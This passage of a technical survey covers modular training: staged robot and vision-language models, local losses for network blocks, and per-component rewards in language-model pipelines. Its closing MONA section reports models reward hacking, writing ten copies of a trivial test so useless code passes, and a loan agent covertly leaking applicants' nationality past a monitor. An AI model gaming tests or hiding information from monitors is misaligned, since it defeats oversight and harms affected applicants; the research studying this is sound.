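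A connector can also need retraining because a module it connects to has changed. Iyengar, Geiger and Kühne (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones*, removed six of the 22 layers in a model's language backbone and ran some of the remaining layers repeatedly. They repaired the backbone by training it on text, with an extra loss that kept its outputs close to those of the original model to limit the mismatch with the old connector. Some mismatch remained, so they retrained the connector alone before training the whole model. The finished model averaged 58.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 55.8 for the full-size model after the same three stages. Dropping the text stage lowered the score by 3.7 points.

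### Adding an action expert to a robot model

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained the robot model π0.5 in two stages. They first trained the backbone for 280,000 steps to output everything as discrete tokens, including words, object locations and compressed movements. They then attached an action expert with random parameters and trained the whole model for another 80,000 steps, keeping the token loss and the web data so that the model would not lose its language skills. The expert's early gradients were still uninformative, but the backbone had already learned to represent movements. Driess and colleagues later merged the two stages into one by adding the stop-gradient.

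π0.5 was better than π0 at tidying rooms it had never seen, even when π0 trained for 300,000 steps. This does not isolate the effect of the stages, because π0.5 also learned from web data and labelled subtasks. A version that had the same two stages but trained only on robot movements did worse than π0.5.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, pretrain the expert as well. They trace the damage to an imbalance in robot data, where each recording pairs many images with a single instruction. If the images show a drawer, for instance, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Write a for the action, v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and H for uncertainty. Then

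H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The left side is how much the instruction helps predict the action, and the right side is how uncertain the instruction is once the images are known. If the right side is small, a robot that ignores its instructions has almost the same training loss as one that follows them. A randomly initialized expert tends to learn this shortcut, and its gradients push the backbone toward it too.

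APT's first stage freezes the backbone and trains ten of the expert's 20 layers, without instructions, to learn which movements are plausible given the images. The second stage inserts the other ten layers, adds the instructions and trains the whole model, with the backbone's learning rate set to one tenth of the expert's. Xu and colleagues compared four versions on simulated pick-and-place tasks.

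| Expert pretrained | Expert's gradient reaches backbone | Seen objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| No | No | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

When everything trained together, pretraining the expert added 10 points on seen objects and 24 to 28 points on the other tests. As in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the order of training mattered most on unfamiliar inputs. Xu and colleagues conclude that a robot doesn't need a stop-gradient to generalise to new instructions. However, their versions with a stop-gradient apparently had no other loss to train the backbone, which makes them closer to freezing it than to knowledge insulation.

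APT also beat π0.5 on a real robot, succeeding in 28 of 40 trials on the hardest pick-and-place test, compared with 16 for π0.5. The two models have different backbones and represent movements differently, so this result is weaker evidence about the order of training. On LIBERO, where the test tasks match the training tasks, APT scored 96.1% and π0.5 scored 96.9%.

Staging does not always help. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) describes WALL-OSS, a robot model whose developers froze the backbone while they trained the action head, then unfroze the backbone. Wall-OSS-0.5 trains in a single stage, and a version that switched from stop-gradient to joint training scored 7.4 points lower than one trained jointly throughout. That test measured progress on five fixed tasks, whereas APT's largest gains came with new objects and containers.

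### What a joint stage does to earlier interfaces

Most of these staged training recipes, including the one for the self-driving system UniAD, end by training all the modules together. During that final stage, an interface stays the same only if the joint losses happen to preserve it or something else constrains it.

*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* compares the backbone's scores on five image tests before and after joint training. Scores fell by 15.0 points on general questions about photographs and by 5.5 on another set of general questions. They rose by 3.9 on understanding scenes, 11.0 on choosing where to place things and 21.8 on locating objects the robot has to handle. The average rose by 3.2 points despite the 15-point loss. Whether the backbone kept its role depends on whether the designers specified that role as answering general questions about images or as finding things for a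 robot.

Black and colleagues tested a readable interface in the robot model π0.5, which writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow" before it moves, then bases its movements on that subtask instead of the original command. They replaced the model's subtasks with ones chosen by a human expert, expecting these to set an upper limit on performance, but the robot did slightly better with its own. The part that produces movements may have adapted to the model's way of writing subtasks, or the model may have chosen better subtasks or chosen them at better moments. The final score is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

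The same problem affects APT, whose scores don't show how well the backbone kept its role during joint training. Xu and colleagues take the robot's success with new instructions as a sign that the backbone kept its understanding of language. But pretraining the expert also raised scores by 6 to 50 points in the versions where the expert's gradient never reached the backbone, so much of the improvement must come from the expert itself.

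### Rerunning each module's tests after every stage

Developers can check roles more directly by testing the modules separately throughout training:

1. Before the first stage, write a test for each trained module based on its role, and save its score and parameters. Test a new module as soon as its first stage ends.
2. After every stage, rerun all the tests and compare each score separately, without averaging them. Include frozen modules, using the inputs they now receive.
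3. If a module outputs hidden features, test it twice, once with its original output layer and once with a newly fitted one. If only the first score falls, the information is still there but its form has changed, and other modules may misread it.
4. Put the saved version of an upstream module back into the current system. If the final score drops, the downstream modules have come to depend on the changes.
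5. If a test fails, return to the previous stage's parameters and change the next stage, for example by lowering a learning rate, freezing a module or adding data for the lost skill.

There is evidence for parts of this procedure. Boursier and Flammarion used the refitted test in the third step to measure distortion. Every method that trained the inner layer reached almost zero training loss, so only a test on the old task showed which ones had damaged the old features. After scores dropped in its pilot runs, the Wall-OSS-0.5 team did something like the last step, adding 12 million examples about locating objects and judging positions from a robot's viewpoint. The final model improved on those skills but still lost ground on general questions. None of these studies compared retesting after every stage with testing only the finished system, so we don't know how much damage the extra tests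 would prevent.

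## Local losses for the modules of one network

Developers can also use stop-gradients to divide a single network that has no designed modules. They cut it into blocks of consecutive layers and give each block its own loss, which trains only that block. Each block then counts as a module because it has its own inputs, outputs, parameters and training target. Developers usually do this for efficiency, because in end-to-end training a block can't update until the gradient has come back through every later block, and the computer has to store the block's intermediate values until then.

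### Greedy training with auxiliary classifiers

Block k receives the output of the block before it and computes

h_k = f_k( sg(h_{k−1}) ), with h_0 = x.

A small auxiliary classifier g_k predicts the correct answer y directly from h_k, and the block's loss is

L_k = ℓ( g_k(h_k), y ).

The last block uses the network's real output layer. For each batch of examples, the algorithm is:

1. Run block 1 and its classifier, and compute L_1.
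2. Update block 1 and its classifier with the gradient of L_1.
3. Pass block 1's output to block 2 as a constant and do the same there, continuing to the last block.

After training, developers discard the auxiliary classifiers. The method is greedy because each loss rewards only immediate accuracy, whatever later blocks might need.

In an older, sequential version, each block finishes training before the next one starts. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) used this version to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs*, Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) trained the blocks in parallel and stored each block's outputs in a buffer, so that the next block could keep learning while it waited for new ones.

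### Greedy InfoMax, a local loss without labels

Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, replaced the classifiers with a self-supervised loss, which needs no labels. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, cuts a picture into overlapping patches. Each block encodes every patch, and its loss measures how well the encoding of one patch identifies the encoding of another patch lower in the same picture, among random alternatives:

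L = −Σ_d E[ log( exp(z_{t+d}ᵀ W_d z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_jᵀ W_d z_t) ) ].

Here z_t is the block's encoding of patch t, z_{t+d} is its encoding of the patch d steps further on, W_d is a learned matrix, and j runs over the true patch and the alternatives. Minimising this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between a block's output and nearby parts of its input, so it favours encodings that keep the information neighbouring patches share.

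Löwe and colleagues trained three blocks this way and then fitted a linear classifier to the last block's output. They compared the results with those of end-to-end training on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabeled photographs.

| Type of loss | End to end | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| Supervised | 71.4% | 65.2% |

With the self-supervised loss, local training scored 1.4 points higher than end-to-end training, a difference within the variation between runs. With labels, it scored 6.2 points lower. Results on speech were less favourable. Greedy InfoMax identified 62.5% of speech sounds, compared with 64.9% for its end-to-end counterpart and 73.4% for blocks trained with labels. It identified speakers 99.4% of the time. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording while the sounds change, so a loss based on what neighbouring segments share favours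 information about the voice.

### Why later blocks stop helping

An early block can discard information that a later block needs because its own small auxiliary classifier can't use it. Suppose the correct answer is 1 if two input bits differ and 0 if they match, and a third bit equals the correct answer 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two of the three bits, and its auxiliary classifier is linear. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the best linear classifier has a loss of 0.69 on the first two bits, no better than ignoring them, and 0.50 on the third. The first block therefore keeps the third bit and drops at least one of the others. The second block could have computed the answer exactly from the first two bits, but now it can be right at most 80% of the time.

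Gomez, Key and colleagues (2020), in *Interlocking Backpropagation*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier with four blocks. The second block's auxiliary classifier was already almost as accurate as the whole network, so the last two blocks added little. A second cause is that blocking the gradient prevents later layers from correcting errors in earlier features. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, point to a proof that joint training allows this correction in restricted kinds of network.

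### Penalising large changes

Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Module-wise Training of Neural Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme*, tried to stop early blocks from destroying information by penalising how far each block moves its input. Block T and its classifier F minimise the sum over the training examples of

ℓ( F(T(z)), y ) + (1/2τ) ‖T(z) − z‖²,

where z is the block's input and a smaller τ makes the penalty stronger. A change to z now has to reduce the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty, so information that isn't useful yet tends to stay in place. Karkar and colleagues call this a transport regularizer, after the mathematics of moving one distribution to another at least cost. They prove that, with ideal blocks, the method is equivalent to a known optimisation scheme in which each block takes a short step towards separating the classes. The guarantee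 that these steps reach the best solution needs a convexity condition, and they accept that real losses usually don't meet it.

They tested networks of four blocks on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

| Network | Greedy | Greedy with penalty | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 56.2% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.4% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 63.6% | 63.7% | 62.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 62.3% |

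The end-to-end scores come from another team's paper. On the three ResNets, even greedy training without the penalty beats them, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the advantage. Adding the penalty to greedy training raises the score by 0.1 to 1.9 points. The penalty keeps each signal close to the previous one but doesn't tie it to an agreed meaning, so it doesn't give a block a role.

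### Interlocking backpropagation

Gomez and colleagues instead let gradients cross a limited number of block boundaries. In their N-wise training, block k learns from the auxiliary loss of block k + N − 1. Setting N to 1 gives greedy training, and setting it to the number of blocks gives end-to-end training. With N = 2 in the three-bit example, the first block would learn from the second block's loss and keep the two bits that determine the answer.

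| Dataset | End to end | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | 75.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% | 76.3% |

On a small network, overlapping pairs of blocks also beat greedy training with blocks twice the size. This suggests that information from the final loss reaches early blocks through the chain of overlapping pairs. In language models, end-to-end training was still better after the same number of steps, but N = 1 and N = 2 were better after eight days of training because each step was faster. Overlap improves accuracy but somewhat reduces separation, since neighbouring blocks that share a gradient can develop an encoding that only they use.

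### What the optimality proofs cover

Duan and Príncipe (2021), in *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation*, survey methods that they call provably optimal, meaning they are proven to reach an optimal solution in reasonably general settings. In the main type, the first module is trained to minimise a proxy loss that doesn't depend on the second module's parameters. The first module is then held fixed while the second is trained to minimise the real loss. One such proxy pushes examples of different classes apart. Under certain assumptions, any first module that minimises this proxy can be paired with a second module that achieves the lowest possible real loss.

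The theorem's main condition is that the second module is a single linear layer, so it covers a network split just before the output layer but not one whose earlier layers are split further. A result for more modules needs stronger assumptions. The proxy is also only required to agree with the real loss at its minimum, so a module too small to get near that minimum may learn something unhelpful.

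The survey lists several local methods that match or slightly beat end-to-end training on ImageNet, most of them with two to four blocks. It reports no established proof of optimality for these methods. Its evidence that local training can perform well is stronger than its title's claim about proofs suggests, but that evidence and the proofs mostly concern different methods.

### Local losses in language models in 2026

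A language model predicts over tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the thousand or fewer classes in these image-classification tests. Moon and colleagues trained language models on about 20 tokens per parameter and measured how much greedy training raised the final loss. They compared a simple auxiliary head, a head containing a Transformer layer, and a third version in which the first block's head also predicted the token after next.

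| Parameters | Blocks | Simple head | Transformer head | First block predicts two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125 million | 4 | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400 million | 2 | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400 million | 4 | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

The smallest increase in loss for the larger model, 0.027, is about 1.1% of its end-to-end loss. In every version, the increase more than doubles when the number of blocks goes from two to four. The models train on the same text but use different amounts of computation. With four blocks and 400 million parameters, the heads in the last column add 48% to training computation. Each configuration had only one run.

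Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, trained models of up to 2 billion parameters. Their method changes the large matrix that turns a head's output into scores for every token. In end-to-end training, the gradient that reaches block k is

M_kᵀ Wᵀ δ,

where δ is the error in the final scores, W is the network's output matrix and M_k describes how the block's output affects the last layer. Greedy training replaces all three factors with local ones. SOLO restores W by giving every head a read-only copy from the previous training step. Only the final loss updates W, so no gradient crosses between blocks.

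The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text. Lower is better.

| Parameters | End to end | SOLO, 2 blocks | SOLO, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

On six tests of language and reasoning, SOLO's average accuracy was 0 to 0.9 points lower than with end-to-end training. The relative perplexity gap narrows as the models grow. All sizes trained on the same 15 billion tokens, so the largest had the fewest tokens per parameter, but the gap formed within the first 2 billion tokens and then stayed flat. Neither team tested more than four blocks. In a much smaller experiment on byte-level text prediction, *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) trained each of three blocks with its own denoising loss and came within about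 0.04 of the end-to-end loss.

### Narrow interfaces with exact gradients

Narrowing the interface doesn't require blocking the gradient. Lee and Abdu Jyothi (2026), in *LBI*, divided language models into six or seven regions that pass on only a vector m_k of 16 to 64 numbers. Each region also receives the original word vectors. The gradient for m_k is

∂L/∂m_k = J_kᵀ · ∂L/∂m_{k+1}, with J_k = ∂m_{k+1}/∂m_k.

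Because J_k is a small matrix, computers can combine the matrices for all regions in parallel instead of working backwards through the regions one at a time. The gradients are exact for this architecture, so the method trains the network end to end through a narrow interface.

With a vector of 16 numbers, the final loss was 0.16–0.35 higher than in ordinary models with 47–61 million parameters in their main layers. Using 64 numbers barely helped, so the higher loss probably comes more from how the regions connect than from the vector's length. An auditor would have less to record and could easily replace the whole signal, but joint training can still give those 16 numbers any meaning.

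### Layers trained apart and recombined

In *Mixture of Training*, Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues (2026) trained the two halves of a 12-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter language model separately. They first trained a four-layer model, the aligner, then froze it and cut it in two. They then trained each half of the larger model in place of the corresponding half of the aligner, using the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The two halves never exchanged gradients, but both learned to work with the same frozen model, much like the experts in FlexOlmo.

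| Training | Perplexity | Computation (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | 15.0 | 268 |
| Separate halves, no aligner | 38.9 | 105 |
| Separate halves with aligner | 19.3 | 158 |
| The same, then short joint training | 15.9 | 189 |
| Longer separate and joint training | 15.0 | 285 |

The aligner made the halves much more compatible, but before joint training the 12-layer model was only slightly better than the four-layer aligner alone, which had a perplexity of 20.7. Splitting the model into four parts instead of two raised perplexity before joint training to 24.8. The last version matched end-to-end training, but it uses more computation unless at least three models share the aligner.

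The joint stage closes the performance gap but removes the protection that the aligner gave the interface. Putting half of the aligner back into the finished model would show how much the interface had changed. Sabry and colleagues report only perplexity, and say that explaining the mechanism would require direct measurements at the boundaries.

### What a local loss needs to define a role

When every block is trained on the final task's loss, training is local but all the blocks learn the same task. In Moon and colleagues' four-block models, the first block alone reached almost the same loss as the whole network, and each block acted as its own next-token predictor. Sakamoto and Sato (2024) found in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* that layers behaved more differently from one another under end-to-end training than when trained layer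 by layer. Blocking gradients between parts of a network and training each part on the task loss can therefore make the parts less specialised.

Local losses give an auditor a readable prediction at each boundary. In SOLO, the intermediate predictions agreed with the final one 71–75% of the time, compared with 16–51% when the middle layers of an end-to-end model were read through its output matrix. These predictions show what the network would output if it stopped early, but not what each block contributes.

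A stop-gradient and a local loss don't guarantee that a module keeps its intended role. Suppose the voice assistant's developers put a stop-gradient after the transcriber and train the transcriber with a small head that predicts the user's command. The interpreter's gradients no longer reach the transcriber, but the transcriber is learning to interpret commands, and it can drop any word that doesn't help predict them. To train it to transcribe, the developers need a target defined without reference to the command, such as a human transcript. Greedy InfoMax's target is also defined without reference to the final task, but it is the same for every block, so it doesn't give the blocks different roles.

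The target must also be hard to reach without learning what the block is meant to learn. Moon and colleagues tried a loss like Greedy InfoMax's in a language model, where each block had to pick out its own later states from a set of alternatives. The first block learned to encode only the position of each token, which was enough to pick the right state, and the final loss stalled at about 7.25 instead of 2.9. When they chose alternatives with the same position as the right state and added the next-token loss, the block combined position with information about which document the text came from. The final loss was still 0.154 higher than with end-to-end training.

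The loss must also apply to the signal that the next block receives. If a private head stands between the signal and the loss, the block can use any code that the head can decode, and two blocks with the same target may use different codes. SOLO's shared matrix reduces this freedom, although each head still has its own layers. Even a loss that meets all these conditions doesn't prevent leakage, which developers must limit separately.

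## Separate rewards for each component of a language-model pipeline

When the components of a system pass text to one another, gradients can't flow between them, so developers often train them by reinforcement learning. Developers can base a component's reward on its own specification or estimate the reward from the system's final result, and what the component learns depends on that choice.

Suppose a user tells the voice assistant "give me a shout in ten minutes". The interpreter sets the right timer 50% of the time when given the correct transcript, and 95% of the time when given the false transcript "set a timer for ten minutes". A reward based on the transcriber's specification compares the transcript with the spoken words, so the correct transcript scores 1 and the false one scores 0. If the reward is instead estimated from the final result, the correct transcript scores 0.5 and the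 false one scores 0.95. Either could serve as the transcriber's separate reward, but only the one based on the specification trains it to write down what the user said.

### One final reward for every module

The simplest outcome-derived reward gives every module the system's final score. MMOA-RAG, the system in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer generator in this way around a fixed retriever. The three components share one language model with 8 billion parameters, and component i receives

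R_i = F1 + P_i,

where F1 is the final answer's word overlap with the reference answer and P_i is a penalty. The rewriter loses 0.5 for writing more than four sub-questions, the selector loses 1 for repeating a document number or breaking the format, and the generator loses 0.5 for a very long answer. Another term discourages all three from moving far from a version that had practised each role on labelled examples. None of the penalties checks whether the sub-questions mean the same as the user's question.

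| Question set | Labelled examples only | After joint training | Joint training without a selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 43.0 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| AmbigQA | 46.7 | 48.6 | 47.5 |

Joint training raised F1 by about two to four points. The evidence that it also taught the generator to do the selector's filtering is indirect. Even before joint training, adding the selector lowered F1 by 0.3 points on HotpotQA and raised it by a little over one point on AmbigQA, so the generator had little useful filtering to take over.

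The selector can output only document numbers, the word "Document" and commas. So whatever reward it receives, it can't rewrite a document, and it can leak information only through which documents it picks and their order.

*Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more general method called mmGRPO. It runs the whole program 12 times on the same input and scores each final output. It then groups the outputs that one module produced at the same point in each run, such as the second search query. Every output in the group gets its run's final score, standardised within the group as in AgentFlow. A good query therefore gets a low score if a later module's mistake ruins the final output.

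The experiments tested two 8-billion-parameter models on two multi-module programs. In the privacy program, one module removes private details from a request before it is sent to a stronger outside model, and another uses that model's response to write the reply. The fact-checking program searches in four rounds for evidence about a claim.

| Training | Privacy, Llama 3.1 | Privacy, Qwen3 | Fact-checking, Llama 3.1 | Fact-checking, Qwen3 |
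|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 78.3 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Better prompts | 83.9 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| Shared reward | 83.9 | 83.3 | 60.2 | 71.0 |
| Better prompts, then shared reward | 86.5 | 81.1 | 68.3 | 71.5 |

The privacy program's final score combines the quality of the reply with the amount of private information that reached the outside model, so the shared reward includes part of the first module's specification. Most final scores don't measure how well any individual module does its own job.

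When the reward has no such term, training can change what a module writes in an interface field, as it did in the fact-checking program. One module records notes in a field called key_facts, which another module reads before writing the next query. Ziems and colleagues looked at examples where training had improved the result. In one, the untrained module had recorded as a fact that the Manning Field is named after Eli Manning, although this was part of the claim being checked and no retrieved passage supported it. The trained module instead noted that the search results didn't mention this, so the query-writing module could tell what to look for.

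The trained module's note is more accurate and helps the system. But the field now mixes facts with remarks about missing evidence, so a program that treats every entry as a fact would misread those remarks. This is a benign case of interface drift. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such drift happens.

### Learning a local reward from the final result

A shared reward doesn't indicate which module caused a success or failure. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, address this by learning a separate reward function for each component. The function r_k(x_k, y_k) takes only component k's input and output and returns a number. It should satisfy a local-global alignment condition. For any two possible outputs y⁺ and y⁻,

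r_k(x_k, y⁺) ≥ r_k(x_k, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻],

where R is the final score and E averages over the random behaviour of the components downstream. In other words, an output with a higher local reward should lead to an equal or better final result on average.

Optimas collects training data for r_k as follows:

1. Run the system as far as component k.
2. Sample two different outputs from that component.
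3. Run the rest of the system several times from each output and average the final scores.
4. Label the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.

It then trains the reward function to minimise a ranking loss,

−E[ log σ( r_k(x_k, y⁺) − r_k(x_k, y⁻) ) ],

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r_k scores y⁺ two points above y⁻, the loss is 0.13. If it scores y⁺ two points below, the loss is 2.13.

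Optimas can now improve each component against its own reward by whatever method suits it, such as reinforcement learning for a model's parameters or a search over wordings for a prompt. It keeps a change only if the final score rises on a small validation set. Every accepted change makes the reward functions less accurate, because upstream outputs now lead to different results and downstream components receive unfamiliar inputs. Optimas therefore gathers a few new comparisons after each change and updates the reward functions.

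| System | Before training | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code writing | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best competing method, but for product recommendation and code writing they did not compare against the highest competing score in their results. Using the highest score for every task, and counting the system's score before training as a competing score, gives an average gain of 10.6%. The learned rewards picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time, while GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance.

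Under certain conditions, the method provably converges to a point where no change to a single component can raise the final score, though changing two together might.

### Why a local reward can still cause drift

The alignment condition doesn't include component k's specification. The reward function is local because it takes only one component's input and output, but it learns what counts as a good output entirely from the final score. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove, again under certain conditions, that when the other components stay fixed, training component k on the ideal local reward favours the same behaviour as training it on the final score.

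In the voice assistant, the third step gives the false transcript an average of 0.95 and the correct one 0.5. Optimas therefore labels the false transcript y⁺, and the reward function learns to score it higher. In the two-module example with b fixed at 2.5, the local reward also ranks a = 2.4 above the correct value of 2. If b later rises to 3, the updated reward ranks 2 above 2.4. So module A's target changes whenever module B changes, even though A's role stays the same.

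In a mild example from the HotpotQA system, the local reward for the answer generator came to score short answers higher, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues attribute this to the final score, F1, which falls when an answer contains extra words. Developers may want short answers from the last component, but the final score can influence earlier components in the same way.

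One advantage of a learned reward function is that developers can inspect it by altering a component's output and seeing how the reward changes, as Wu, Sarthi and colleagues suggest. For example, the assistant's developers could compare the rewards for correct and false transcripts before training the transcriber. If false transcripts scored higher, the developers would know to expect drift.

### Rewarding correct steps in mathematics

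In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had already compared the two sources of reward within a single language model, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems. Outcome-based training used only the final answers, while process-based training used human-written solutions or human judgements of each step. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often at least one step was wrong.

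| Training | Selecting among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers led to far more right answers with faulty reasoning. It also needed only one to four tokens of labelling per problem, instead of hundreds. The figures for reasoning errors are noisy because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if only errors marked by both raters counted, and 31.7% if errors marked by either rater counted.

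One result was more favourable to outcome-derived rewards. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They also trained a version whose only human solutions were five examples in its prompt. Training it with this reward model, instead of final answers alone, cut wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

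A reward derived from outcomes can therefore come close to a specification, but probably only when wrong intermediate outputs rarely lead to good results, as is usually true in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other settings undesirable behaviour may help produce highly rated outcomes, as the false transcript does in the voice assistant.

### Letting users say which module failed

Specification-derived training needs someone to judge each module's output, which takes a lot of work. Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) reduced this work in *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* by having users locate the fault. Their agent built and moved things in a world of blocks, with one module that turned commands into a formal program and another that found the objects a command mentioned. After each command, users who knew nothing about the agent's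 design answered simple questions about whether it had done the task, understood the command and seen the right objects.

The system sent each failure to a second group of workers, who wrote the correct output for the module at fault. It then retrained and redeployed the module. The final result helped determine which examples people labelled, but the labels came from the module's specification. The language module was never rewarded for misreading a command in a way that happened to produce the right action.

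Of the commands that users marked as misunderstood and workers then labelled, 89% were real language errors, but users marked only an estimated 43% of such errors. Misreadings that still lead to the right action are probably among the easiest to miss, because the user sees nothing wrong. If so, users would be least likely to report the errors that training on final results can encourage.

Sun and colleagues ran 22 rounds. Retraining only on failed commands caused harmful feedback effects in early rounds, so they began labelling and using all commands, which removed much of the saving from using only failures. The language and vision modules both improved on new data but got worse on their original test data. A final round of training on the original data nearly restored their scores on the original tests and kept part of the improvement on new data. The agent had no end-to-end version to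 compare against, so the performance gap is unknown.

### Stopping later rewards from reaching earlier steps

Even when each step has its own reward, ordinary reinforcement learning trains it on the sum of that reward and the rewards for later steps. An agent therefore learns to produce steps that look good and also set up a high score later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing the later rewards to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

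At step i, with the situation s_i and the action a_i, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j) ],

where r is the reward and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

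In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update for the first component of a two-component pipeline is the average of (r₁ + r₂) · ∇ log p(s | x), where s is the component's output for input x, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two steps. MONA's only change is to drop r₂. This keeps the second step's reward from training the first component, as a stop-gradient would for a loss if the components passed a continuous signal instead of discrete text, and r₁ acts as the first component's own loss.

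Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA gives an agent no incentive to control anything after the current step. An agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could raise the total reward it is trained to maximise. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the agent's action through that thing to a reward included in the total. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the total includes only r^I and r^A at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to control only the current situation and those two rewards. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer whose approval it needs.

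#### Writing tests, then code

In the first of two experiments with language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of tests it passed. Both training methods used the same rewards.

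With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote ten copies of a test whose list was already sorted, followed by code that returned the list unchanged. Its observed reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate high-quality tests. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the list.

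The interface here is the set of tests, which is supposed to describe the problem. Under ordinary training, each test stayed correct, but the set stopped describing the problem. MONA avoided this even though its first-step reward didn't check coverage either. An incomplete specification may therefore be enough to preserve an interface if no other reward rewards the module for exploiting what the specification omits.

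The performance gap is negative when measured by the observed reward but positive when measured by the separate tests. The experiment was somewhat artificial because it prompted the model to be a bad programmer, leaving room for training to improve it.

#### Summarising a loan application, then deciding

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so the highest average reward possible without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

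The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained agent scored higher. Both received almost no penalties from the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinarily trained agent was therefore passing information about nationality from the first step to the second without the monitor detecting it.

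An intervention revealed this leakage, which monitoring did not detect. The monitor's penalty also seems to have done little to protect the interface. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the decision trained the summary.

### When approval depends on a frozen partner

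In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tested a local reward derived from outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen decision model and used the score of that model's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, and the frozen model couldn't adapt to it, but the leak returned and changing the nationality again changed the decisions.

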